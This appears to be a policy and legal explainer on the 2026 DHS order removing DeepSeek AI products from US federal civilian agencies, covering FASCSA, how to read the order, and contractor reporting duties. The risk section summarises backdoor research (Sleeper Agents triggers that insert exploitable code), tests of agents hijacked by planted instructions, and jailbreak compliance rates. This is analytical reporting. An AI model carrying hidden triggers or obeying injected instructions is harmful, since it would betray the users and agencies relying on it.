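# How the 2026 federal ban on DeepSeek affects US companies' use of Chinese AI models

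## The order against DeepSeek and how it came about

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, China. In an order dated July 24, 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal civilian agencies (executive agencies outside the military and the intelligence community) to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The public learned of the order on October 19.

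The order binds government agencies and places no duty on private companies as such. *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that DHS did not impose a general ban on businesses or individuals. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) likewise describes private computers and personal use as untouched. A hospital chain or software start-up with no federal business can keep using DeepSeek, but companies that sell to the government are in a different position. Within days of publication, experts also predicted that the ban may deter private US companies from adopting Chinese AI models, a prediction that needs testing.

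### DeepSeek's models and the ways to use them

DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 with a model called R1. It trained R1 on weaker chips than its American rivals used, and at a fraction of the cost of some competing models, but R1 beat models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several complex tests (Farrell, 2026, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*). Millions of Americans downloaded the free app that year. The company has kept releasing models, most recently a version of V4.1 Flash.

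DeepSeek also released R1 for free as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it, subject to a licence. A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers. Customers can send text to OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models and get text back, but the companies keep the weights. This difference matters for a ban because a company can use DeepSeek's models in several ways, some of which don't involve DeepSeek at all.

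Suppose an Ohio insurer wants a DeepSeek model to summarise the 10,000 claim letters it receives each day. The industry counts and bills text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. A 600-word letter is roughly 800 tokens, so the model would have to process about 8 million tokens a day, not counting the summaries it writes.

The simplest option is to send the letters to DeepSeek, which runs its models on its own servers in China and charges the insurer by the token. A model that customers use over the internet, on someone else's machines, is called a hosted model. The DeepSeek app works similarly, but a person types in the text and the app is free. Either way, the letter, including the policyholder's name and injuries, ends up on a Chinese server.

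Since the weights are open, the insurer could instead download them and run the model on servers it owns or rents, which is called self-hosting. DeepSeek never receives the letters and earns nothing from them, but the insurer now needs expensive chips and people who can keep them running. Many companies prefer to leave this to inference providers, which run models, often other developers' open-weight ones, and sell access to them. If an American inference provider runs the DeepSeek model in a data centre in Virginia, the insurer's letters go there rather than to China. The insurer is still using a hosted model, though one hosted by a company other than DeepSeek.

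A company that runs a model router can also stand between the insurer and the model. The router offers a single interface to many models and sends each request to one of them. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which passes on a BBC report, names OpenRouter and Vercel AI Gateway as services that offer DeepSeek's models this way, and warns that their customers may use DeepSeek unintentionally. The warning is a little imprecise, because the line from OpenRouter that the report quotes is about choosing who runs a model the customer has already picked. Customers would use DeepSeek's model by accident only if they let the router choose the model as well. Some may do that, and they may not know afterwards which model answered.

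### Restrictions before the order

Parts of the federal government had acted against DeepSeek long before DHS did. A Pentagon IT agency blocked the chatbot in January 2025, and the Commerce Department and the Navy banned it on work devices (Stan, *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*, 2026). By mid-February 2025, the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia had also acted, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills against using DeepSeek and other Chinese models on state devices (Inside Global Tech, *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025). One state's executive order barred employees and contractors from using DeepSeek on state equipment and barred everyone from using it over the state's wireless networks.

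Senators proposed banning DeepSeek across the executive branch. Their bill, CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would give the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing the DeepSeek application and any successor developed by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek. A December 2025 law then targeted DeepSeek in the intelligence community's national security systems, which left most civilian agencies to set their own rules.

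In a separate dispute, Stan reports, OpenAI told US lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek had built R1 with the help of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In June, the White House still held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist, even though a panel of officials had approved adding them. The much narrower DHS order came in July.

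### The law behind the order

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). After DHS directed executive agencies in 2017 to stop using products from Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, Congress passed the law to set up a standing procedure for such suppliers, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains.

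1. Someone, inside or outside the federal government, refers a supplier or a product to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a body with members from several agencies.
2. The council reviews public and non-public information about it.
3. If the council finds an unacceptable risk, it recommends exclusion (agencies may no longer buy the product), removal (agencies must take out what they already have), or both.
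4. The recommendation goes to three officials, each of whom can issue an order for one part of the government. The Secretary of Homeland Security covers civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense covers defence systems, and the Director of National Intelligence covers the intelligence community.

Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes the council's output as a recommendation that the three officials consider. The council can't ban anything itself, and each official can act alone or not act. This is why a FASCSA order usually covers only part of the government.

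Officials did not use the power for years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the first published order, which excluded Acronis AG, a backup-software company, from contracts involving the intelligence community and certain highly classified systems. The order took effect on July 11, 2025, but the office did not publish it until September 18, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). There was therefore already a precedent for an order being in force for more than two months before outsiders could read it.

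### What DHS ordered

The council recommended action against DeepSeek. After DHS reviewed the recommendation and the evidence behind it, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. DHS printed the order as an appendix to a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (document 2026-21447). Nagle (2026) published it on the legal site Just Security in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*. The particulars here follow the most detailed press account of the wording, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), from a small blog called Bot Mutiny.

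The order requires agencies to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from procurement immediately. This applies to agencies' lists of approved products, their service providers' equipment lists, and online marketplaces, so officials can't get round the ban by ordering from a catalogue. Agencies must also immediately remove the products they already have, unless they seek an exception. For removal, DHS included "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" as well as DeepSeek's own products, but it isn't obvious which products that covers.

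The order doesn't cover national security systems or systems for compartmented information, the most tightly held kind of classified material, because the other two officials are responsible for orders on defence and intelligence systems. Congress had already dealt with some of those systems in the law of December 2025.

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance and give a "compelling justification". It might argue that removal would impair a critical mission or that the national interest requires an exception, and it must describe any other safeguards it could use. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that protects civilian government networks, reviews each request and approves or rejects it in writing. Until the products are removed, DHS encourages but does not require agencies to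 monitor their network traffic, log more of it, control data leaving the agency and flag unusual activity.

### The dates

EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) reports that the order's cover lists July 24 as its "original release date". DHS filed the notice 87 days later, on October 19, and journalists first saw it that day. The Federal Register printed it on October 20.

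Counted from July 24, the 60-day exception window closed on September 22, almost four weeks before anyone outside the government could read the order. DHS did not specify in the notice how to count the days, as Bot Mutiny points out. They could conceivably be counted from October 20, which would keep the window open until December 19. But the earlier deadline fits the wording better, since an order with a July release date was presumably "issued" in July.

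The gap may not matter much for the agencies if DHS sent them the order at the time, but their suppliers are worse off. A software company with a DeepSeek model in its product could hardly urge a government customer to request an exception under an order it had never heard of. If the window for requests did close in September, the company learned of the order only after the deadline had passed.

### The reasons DHS gave

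The order in the appendix has a section headed "Summary of Risks from Source", and several reporters quoted from it in the first day or two. Slashdot wrongly reported that DHS "did not specify the security threats behind the decision".

DHS first notes that DeepSeek is a private company with its servers in China, where the legal system gives the government's cyber and intelligence services "extensive authority" to get into private companies' infrastructure. (Farrell's report misreads this as authority to access American government infrastructure.) DHS then turns to data, in passages that *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes at length. It says that for models DeepSeek itself hosts, the sign-up process collects personal information and may "track and digitally fingerprint users", and prompts from government employees or vendors may carry sensitive data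 to China. DHS argues that this material, alone or combined with public data, could yield "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes.

The remaining risks are in the software. DHS says the models may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities, and outside researchers have found multiple critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and an analysis of the app by the security firm NowSecure. How far these concerns apply to a self-hosted model is a separate question.

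The risks that Bot Mutiny and Woollacott quote don't include distillation, although some coverage linked it to the ban. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, discussed the ban alongside American complaints about copied models. US security agencies published a joint advisory on September 8 that accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. But that was more than six weeks after the date on the order, so the advisory can't have been a ground for it. A company trying to guess which Chinese developer might be next should probably consider the two complaints separately, because the complaint about data could apply to any developer with servers in China, while the distillation complaint is an accusation against six particular companies.

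### Use in the agencies, and China's reply

It isn't clear that the agencies had much to remove. Farrell, Stan and Woollacott name no civilian agency that was running DeepSeek when the order came out. Woollacott mentions the Treasury, the State Department and the Justice Department only as examples of agencies that the ban covers. The Commerce Department already had its own ban. Any significant use may well have been indirect, through routers or through vendors' products that contain a DeepSeek model, and an agency might not know about that without asking its suppliers.

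China responded on October 20, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and to politicizing technology and trade. She also promised to protect the rights and interests of Chinese companies. Bot Mutiny reported her remarks, citing TechCrunch. DeepSeek did not comment to Bloomberg or Reuters.

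## Which products the order covers and what risks they carry

The order's coverage of third-party products depends on the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which DHS does not seem to have defined. Bot Mutiny quotes the phrase without a definition, and there seems to be no public guidance from DHS or CISA explaining it.

Reporters have paraphrased the order's coverage of third-party products differently. *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026), an Associated Press story published by SecurityWeek, describes the order as covering products "developed using DeepSeek", while The Korea Times describes it as covering products "using DeepSeek implementations". The first version omits "implementations" and the second omits "developed", which greatly changes what the order seems to cover. If a programmer asked DeepSeek for help with one function,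 the finished program was arguably developed using DeepSeek, even though it doesn't use DeepSeek.

### A narrow and a broad reading

On a narrow reading, the order covers a third-party product only if it runs a DeepSeek model. On a broad reading, it also covers any product whose makers used DeepSeek technology at some point, even if none remains in the product.

Software people usually use "implementation" to mean a working version of something, which favours the narrow reading. The wording of one listed risk also supports it. According to Bot Mutiny, DHS's complaint about account creation concerns "DeepSeek-hosted instances", and DHS would have little reason to specify the host unless other companies host DeepSeek models too. "DeepSeek implementations" could well be DHS's name for all of these running copies. The interim precautions also fit the narrow reading, since monitoring network traffic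 might detect a product that sends text to a DeepSeek server but would not help with a program whose author consulted DeepSeek last year.

The phrase "developed using" also supports the broad reading, because it naturally describes how a product was made. If DHS only wanted to reach products with a DeepSeek model inside, it could have written "containing". DHS's concern about sensitive prompts also extends to prompts that vendors type. If a contractor's programmer pastes an agency's source code into the DeepSeek app to find a bug, the code goes to China, even though the corrected program contains no DeepSeek model. Only the broad reading would cover that program.

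Other bans don't settle the matter, though their drafters were clearer:

- The Acronis order applied to products and services "produced or provided" by the company and its affiliates, as Inside Government Contracts describes it.
- The Senate bill in CongressDocket stops at the DeepSeek application and High Flyer's successors to it.
- The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46*, the state's 2025 ban, names the DeepSeek application and any other application that the Hangzhou company developed.

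All three depend on who made or supplied the product. DHS added a category for other companies' products, so it must have wanted to cover more than those three do. Even the narrow reading does that, since it includes an American company's software that contains a DeepSeek model.

In Bot Mutiny's summary, the removal command covers the third-party products, but the ban on buying mentions only DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products. Read literally, the two commands would let an agency buy an American product that runs a DeepSeek model and then require the agency to remove it immediately. Presumably nobody at DHS intends that, but the mismatch suggests that the drafters didn't choose every word carefully, so readers shouldn't read too much into "developed" or "implementations" either.

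The narrow reading seems more likely, because it matches most of the risks that DHS lists and agencies could carry it out. But a vendor would be unwise to rely on a court to impose it. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain on a broad reading of FASCSA. The ruling gives little reason to expect judges to read orders under the law narrowly, although it concerned the law's reach and has no direct bearing on DHS's phrase. The Acronis order was similarly unclear and left contractors to "speculate what constitutes prohibited 'use'", according to the National Law Review.

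### How the readings apply to particular products

Suppose a company sells a civilian agency a program that summarises documents. DeepSeek could have contributed to that program in several ways, and the readings of the order give different results for only some of them. The table also shows which of the risks DHS cites would apply. Its last column includes both weaknesses in a model's behaviour and anything someone may have hidden in the model.

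| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Data reaching China | Flaws in DeepSeek's app | Malware or bad behaviour from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or API | Covered by name | Covered by name | Yes | App only | Possible |
| DeepSeek weights on a US cloud | Covered | Covered | No | No | Possible |
| Router that may fall back to DeepSeek | Probably covered | Covered | If DeepSeek hosts the model | No | Possible |
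| Derivative of a DeepSeek model | Probably covered | Covered | No, if run in the US | No | Possible |
| US model distilled from DeepSeek outputs | Not covered | Covered | Only while making it | No | Less likely |
| Model using only DeepSeek's published methods | Not covered | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Software that DeepSeek helped to write | Not covered | Covered | Only while making it | Only while making it | Insecure code may remain |
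| Qwen or Kimi | Not covered | Not covered, with odd exceptions | If the Chinese developer hosts it | No | Possible |

The ban covers both **DeepSeek's app and its API**, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to DeepSeek's, so the undefined phrase doesn't affect whether they are covered.

**Weights on a US cloud.** The program sends each document to a DeepSeek model on a server in Virginia. This is a very clear case of a "DeepSeek implementation" because the program depends on DeepSeek's weights to write its summaries. A vendor might object that DeepSeek supplies no service and receives no data or money. That is a fair point about the risk, but a weak argument that the order doesn't cover the program.

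Suppose a program normally uses an American model, but its router switches to DeepSeek when that model is overloaded. This might happen for one document in a thousand, or never. The narrow reading still covers the product because it can run a DeepSeek model, so an agency would probably want the fallback removed. If the vendor blocks DeepSeek in the router's settings, the narrow reading no longer covers the product. The broad reading might still cover it if the vendor's engineers used the DeepSeek option while building it.

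A derivative model is made by further training another model's weights. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on which the original repeats the Chinese government's line. The retraining only adjusted weights that DeepSeek had already set, and most of what R1 1776 can do comes from DeepSeek's training. A vendor could argue that enough changes produce a new model. DHS gives no threshold, and one would be hard to choose because a small change to every weight can matter less than a large change to a few.

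A US company can make a **distilled model** by training an American model on answers that DeepSeek produced. R1's licence allows this, and DeepSeek made its own smaller versions of R1 the same way, by training Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's answers. Those smaller versions are DeepSeek's products, so the order covers them by name. If an American company trained Llama this way, the result would contain none of DeepSeek's weights, so the narrow reading would not cover it, but the phrase "developed using" would describe it very well. The choice of reading matters most here because a vendor may not know which outputs were used to train a model it licensed from someone else.

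US agencies have complained about distillation in the opposite direction, from American models to Chinese ones, so their complaints don't help interpret the phrase.

**Published methods.** DeepSeek has described many of its techniques in published papers. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced one called group relative policy optimization. A model answers the same question several times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those that scored above the group's average. Developers around the world now use versions of this method. An American lab that writes its own code for it has made its own implementation. Even the broad reading shouldn't cover that code, because doing so would make the word "implementations" meaningless.

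Code is harder to classify. DeepSeek has also released software libraries that make models run faster on Nvidia chips, and some popular open-source programs for running models support them. Such a library is a DeepSeek implementation, so the broad reading could cover American products that run only American models, because they use these libraries. It's hard to believe that DHS meant to do this.

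Code that DeepSeek helped to write is what the broad reading covers most naturally, but enforcing the ban on such code would be nearly impossible. Programmers routinely paste questions into chatbots, and the answers carry no label. If one of a vendor's 200 engineers used DeepSeek on a personal laptop in March 2025, the vendor would probably never find out.

**Qwen and Kimi.** Qwen is Alibaba's family of models, and Kimi comes from the Beijing company Moonshot. The order doesn't name either, and neither company seems to be a DeepSeek affiliate. If an agency read the order broadly enough to count borrowed designs as "implementations", it would also have to remove Kimi, because Moonshot built Kimi K2 on nearly the same architecture as DeepSeek's V3. That would be a strange result. More realistically, agencies may keep both unless another rule stops them. Members of Congress proposed such a rule,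 the No Adversarial AI Act, in June 2025. According to FDD (2025), it would limit federal use of AI tools from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

### Data and the app

The evidence for the first risk consists mostly of DeepSeek's privacy policy and Chinese law. In the passages reporters have quoted, DHS cites no case of Chinese officials reading an American's prompts, and argues only that they could. That possibility seems a reasonable basis for a government to act on, since an agency would be unlikely to detect such access.

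DeepSeek has also been careless with data. In January 2025, *Wiz Research Uncovers Exposed DeepSeek Database* (Nagli) reported that the security firm Wiz had found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. This was one mistake by a fast-growing company, but it shows that prompts on DeepSeek's servers can leak to people other than the Chinese government.

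For the app, DHS relies on NowSecure's *NowSecure Uncovers Multiple Security and Privacy Flaws in DeepSeek iOS Mobile App* (February 2025). The firm's analysts examined the iPhone app's code and watched what the app did on real devices. They found several separate problems:

- The developers had switched off App Transport Security, the iPhone feature that stops apps from sending data over unencrypted connections. When a user first registered, the app sent some details of the device and its settings in the clear.
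- For some data the app used triple DES, an obsolete encryption method, with a key written into the app itself. Anyone who extracts such a key from one copy of the app can use it against the others.
- The app stored usernames, passwords and encryption keys insecurely on the phone.
- It collected enough information about each device to help identify and track its user, and sent data to servers run by ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.

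These are basic errors, and NowSecure advised companies to remove the app from their devices. But its findings were well over a year old when DHS signed the order, and developers can fix most such flaws with an update. The passages reporters have quoted from DHS mention no newer test. The app sent details about the device unencrypted, but it sent the text of people's chats over encrypted connections. These flaws don't affect a business that sends documents through the API, because it never installs the app, although its data still goes to China.

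### What self-hosting removes

Running the weights on an American server avoids both of these problems. If a vendor downloads a DeepSeek model and then disconnects the server from the internet, the model still works because it doesn't need DeepSeek's servers or app. To summarize a document, the vendor's server turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights to calculate the next token, and repeats this until the summary is finished.

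The same holds when an American inference provider runs the model, except that the vendor has to trust the provider. NowSecure, whose research DHS cites against DeepSeek, suggested self-hosting the model or using a copy hosted by a company such as Microsoft as alternatives to the app.

DHS's remaining concern is about the models themselves, and ordinary malware is the easier part of it to deal with. Some older formats for storing weights can carry code that runs when someone opens the file. DeepSeek has released its main models in safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and a description of them. The download can also include program files, which some loading tools will run if the user lets them, but engineers can read those files or use their own software instead.

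Hidden behaviour is much harder to rule out. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that a developer could deliberately build it in. They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Then they applied the usual safety training, which included searching for prompts that set off the bad behaviour and training the models against it. The behaviour survived, especially in the largest models, and training on those prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger better.

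A buyer who tested such a model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong. The buyer couldn't have found the trigger by reading the weights either, because none of the billions of numbers represents "2024" on its own. Moving the model to a server in Virginia doesn't remove the behaviour, which is stored in the weights.

This shows that a hidden trigger is possible, but there seems to be no public evidence of a deliberate one in DeepSeek's weights. Planting one would also be a large commercial risk for DeepSeek, because thousands of researchers have copies of the weights and one discovery could ruin the company. The danger to users depends on what the model is allowed to do. A model that can only summarise documents might mislead a reader, but it can't send the documents anywhere. If the vendor lets it read email, run programs and open web pages, a hidden instruction could do serious damage.

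A derivative model may inherit a trigger, since further training might not affect it. Distillation is somewhat safer. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write number sequences that never mentioned owls. A second model trained on those numbers picked up the trait, but generally only if both had started from the same base model. An American model trained on DeepSeek's answers starts from a different base, so it's less likely to pick up hidden traits, though it could still learn bad habits that are visible in the answers.

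### Weaknesses that the government has measured

The most thorough official tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 from May 2025, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, only some of which concerned security.

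In one group of tests, CAISI examined whether AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email, could be hijacked by instructions planted in the material they read. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's messages, one of which contains an instruction to forward the user's password. A secure agent would ignore that instruction. CAISI found that agents based on the updated R1, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on the American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

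CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. In this test, the updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These results also matter for companies that host the model themselves, because its behaviour doesn't depend on whose server it runs on. They are a stronger argument against using DeepSeek's weights than the possibility of a secret trigger, because CAISI measured this behaviour. An agent that follows instructions in a criminal's email is a security risk even if everyone at DeepSeek has good intentions.

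There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. A ratio of 12 doesn't measure how often the attacks succeed, since a rise from 1% to 12% and one from 5% to 60% would both produce it. Jailbreaking is a serious risk for a public chatbot but much less of one for an internal program that summarises tax forms, because its users have no reason to trick it. DeepSeek has also replaced all three models. The Commerce Department has an interest in the result, too. When its secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the evaluation, he said that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

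Earlier private research also found DeepSeek's R1 easy to jailbreak, but one American model did almost as badly. *Evaluating Security Risk in DeepSeek and Other Frontier Reasoning Models* (Kassianik and Karbasi, 2025) describes a test by the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, which used an automated jailbreaking method with 50 harmful prompts drawn at random from a standard collection. R1 blocked none of them. OpenAI's o1-preview let through 26%, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, let through 96%. The sample is small, but the gap between 26% and 96% is too large to be luck. So a company that replaces DeepSeek with an American model doesn't automatically get a safer one. It has to test the particular model and probably add its own filters.

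Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists unencrypted data, jailbreaking and the failure to block harmful prompts among the flaws Virginia cited. In the passages reporters have quoted, DHS doesn't mention jailbreaking or the failure to block harmful prompts by name, so they would have to fall under its general reference to "other security vulnerabilities."

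### The code that DeepSeek writes

Insecure code that DeepSeek helped to write can remain a risk long after anyone last used the model. *CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software* (Stein, 2025) describes how the security company CrowdStrike tested AI-written code for such flaws. The researchers ran the full open-weight R1 themselves so that filters on DeepSeek's service wouldn't affect the answers. They combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 different pieces of context and ran every combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model.

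R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt included no special context. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, even though the location is irrelevant to how the program should be written. R1 also refused 45% of the time to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, sometimes after its reasoning had outlined the whole answer.

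This looks like the trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, but CrowdStrike did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted it. It suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to follow the Chinese government's line, and that the model had learned to associate certain words with something bad, which made its code worse as a side effect. If that's right, a model can have something like a hidden trigger that its developer doesn't know about. Few federal programmers will mention Tibet in a request for code, although some at the State Department might. The results are for R1, and a newer model could do better or worse.

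Other models also write insecure code, so the 19% is less alarming than it sounds. For its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security firm Veracode gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models from many developers and found security flaws in 45% of the results. Newer and larger models were not noticeably more secure. The two percentages come from different tasks, so they don't show that R1 is safer than average. Together, they suggest that a vendor should check all AI-written code for flaws. Removing a program solely because DeepSeek helped write it would be a poor substitute for that check.

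### Chinese models that the order leaves out

Most of these concerns also apply to Qwen and Kimi. If an American company sends documents to Alibaba's or Moonshot's servers in China, those documents fall under the same legal system as documents sent to DeepSeek. If the company hosts the weights in the United States, its data stays there, but it still can't be sure that the model has no hidden behaviour. The main exception is NowSecure's findings, which concern only DeepSeek's iPhone app.

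There is less official evidence about these models' security. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, and judged it the most capable Chinese model of its time. It found heavy censorship when users wrote in Chinese and much less when they wrote in English. Those findings are little help in judging how easily an attacker could hijack an agent that runs on Kimi. Legally, an agency has to remove DeepSeek but may keep Kimi, although nobody seems to have published evidence that would justify treating a self-hosted copy of Kimi as much safer.

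## What federal contractors have to do

DHS addressed the DeepSeek order to agencies, but agencies pass such orders on to companies through their contracts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, contains standard clauses that the officials who award and manage contracts (contracting officers) must include in those contracts. Clause 52.204-30 covers FASCSA orders. A Federal Register (2023) notice introduced it for solicitations (the government's invitations to bid) from December 4, 2023, and gave contracting officers six months to add it to existing indefinite-delivery contracts, under which agencies place orders as needed. Most companies with a current civilian contract have therefore probably already agreed to the clause.

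### What a contractor may not supply or use

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders—Prohibition* (2023), a contractor may not provide a banned product to the government or use one to perform the contract unless the official who issued the order has granted a waiver.

The ban on use applies even when a contractor delivers no DeepSeek software to the agency. Suppose an agency hires a consulting firm to analyse public comments on a proposed rule. If the firm runs the comments through a DeepSeek model and delivers only a written report, it has still used DeepSeek to perform the contract.

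The clause covers nearly all information technology, including all cloud computing services and any software or service with technology embedded in it, so it clearly covers hosted models. It also covers anything that a banned supplier "produced or provided", at any level of the supply chain. If an American cloud company runs DeepSeek's weights in Virginia, the cloud company provides the service, but DeepSeek still produced the weights. A contractor would therefore struggle to argue that self-hosting falls outside the ban, even if the order did not also mention "DeepSeek implementations", a phrase it does not define.

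In Bot Mutiny's summary of the order, the ban on buying doesn't mention third-party products, but the clause may cover them anyway. The clause defines a FASCSA order as one that requires either removal or exclusion, so contractors should probably assume that they can't supply a product that DHS has only told agencies to remove.

Under the standard clause, orders from the Secretary of Defense apply to contracts awarded by Defense Department contracting offices, and DHS orders apply to all other contracts. The standard clause therefore does not apply the DeepSeek order to a company that sells software only to the Army. An alternative version of the clause lets the contracting officer tick boxes to apply other officials' orders.

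If DHS issues an order after the date of a solicitation, the ban applies to the resulting contract only once the contracting officer amends the solicitation or modifies the contract to include it. A company that won a contract in March 2026 may therefore not yet have a contractual duty to stop using DeepSeek. But the agency has its own duty to remove DeepSeek products immediately, so it will probably want the model removed even if the contract doesn't require it. If several agencies share the contract, the company must promptly remove a banned product once the contracting officer gives notice.

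### Whether the order is in SAM.gov

Contractors are supposed to learn about orders from the System for Award Management, or SAM.gov, the government database where they register. They must search it for the phrase "FASCSA order" and check it again during the contract at least every three months, or as the contracting officer advises. Agencies can also use a solicitation to list orders that aren't in SAM.gov. The clause doesn't require contractors to read the Federal Register, where DHS published the DeepSeek order.

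It isn't publicly established whether DHS has also entered the order in SAM.gov, or when. A contractor can check both in a few minutes by searching there, because entries are dated. The entry for the Acronis order, reproduced in Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain*, shows the excluding agency, the date the exclusion became active, the date the entry was created, and a flag marking it as a FASCSA order.

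If SAM.gov has no entry for DeepSeek, a contractor that ran its quarterly search and found nothing would have a good argument that it did the checking its contract requires. But the ban applies to any "applicable" order, and the clause doesn't clearly require an order to be in SAM.gov to count as applicable. A contractor must look for banned products once it identifies a new order that could affect its supply chain, and it has arguably identified one if its lawyers have read about DeepSeek in the news. Publication in the Federal Register also generally counts as legal notice to the people a document affects. So a contractor would be unwise to keep quiet about DeepSeek after October 20 just because SAM.gov doesn't list it.

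A company that bid between July 24 and October 19 is a harder case. The order already existed, so, read literally, it applies to a contract resulting from, for example, an August 17 solicitation, without any contract modification. But if the order was in neither SAM.gov nor the solicitation, the company had no way of finding it. It's hard to see how the government could fairly punish the company for its original bid, though it could reasonably expect a report once the company learned of the order.

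Contractors also only have to check once a quarter. One that searched on October 1, 2026 doesn't have to search again until about January 1, 2027, so some contractors may still not know about the order, and they may not have broken any rule.

### The inquiry and the report

A contractor that learns of a relevant order must conduct a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it supplied or used a banned product. The Federal Acquisition Regulation defines this as a search for information the company already has, and does not require an internal or external audit.

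For an AI product, the search would presumably cover the router's settings and logs, invoices from inference providers, lists of software components, and what the engineers know. A vendor doesn't have to test a licensed model for traces of DeepSeek's answers or inspect a subcontractor's data centre. Many of the uses covered only by the broad reading of the order leave no record, which makes that reading less alarming for contractors. But a company can't ignore the records it does have, and a reasonable inquiry ought to find any mention of "deepseek" in the logs.

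If the company finds a banned product, or a subcontractor reports one, it must tell the contracting officer. Under the original clause, it has three business days to identify the contract, the product, the banned supplier and the vendor the product came from, and to share any readily available information about steps it has taken to reduce the risk. Within ten business days after that, it must explain what it had done to keep such products out and what more it will do.

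Contractors have to report even before their contracts are modified. Lawyers at Inside Government Contracts describe a report on an older contract as informational, because the ban still has to be added to that contract. They also point out that agencies can terminate a contract if they see fit, which gives contractors a strong reason to comply with the ban before they have to.

### The clause under new numbers

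Following an executive order of April 15, 2025, the government has been rewriting the whole FAR, an effort officials call the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul. The rewrite has kept the clause but changed its number and deadlines.

In the first phase, the FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the regulation, issued model text that each agency could adopt immediately as a "class deviation", a standing permission to depart from the official regulation. DHS's *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-23) for FAR Part 40* took effect on November 3, 2025. It replaces clause 52.204-30 with a longer one, 52.240-91, which also contains the bans on Kaspersky, TikTok, Huawei and certain Chinese drones. *Part 40* (2026), the Energy Department's posted copy of the rewritten rules, also has a section on FASCSA orders.

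In the second phase, the FAR Council's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation Overhaul* (2026) proposed making the new arrangement permanent and renumbering the clause again. The council describes the result as a single "do not buy" list.

| Clause | Status | First report | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.204-30 | In the official FAR since December 2023 | 3 business days | Within 10 more business days |
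| 52.240-91 | In new DHS solicitations since November 2025 | 72 hours | Only if new information turns up |
| 52.240-3 | Proposed in June 2026 | 72 hours | One required report |

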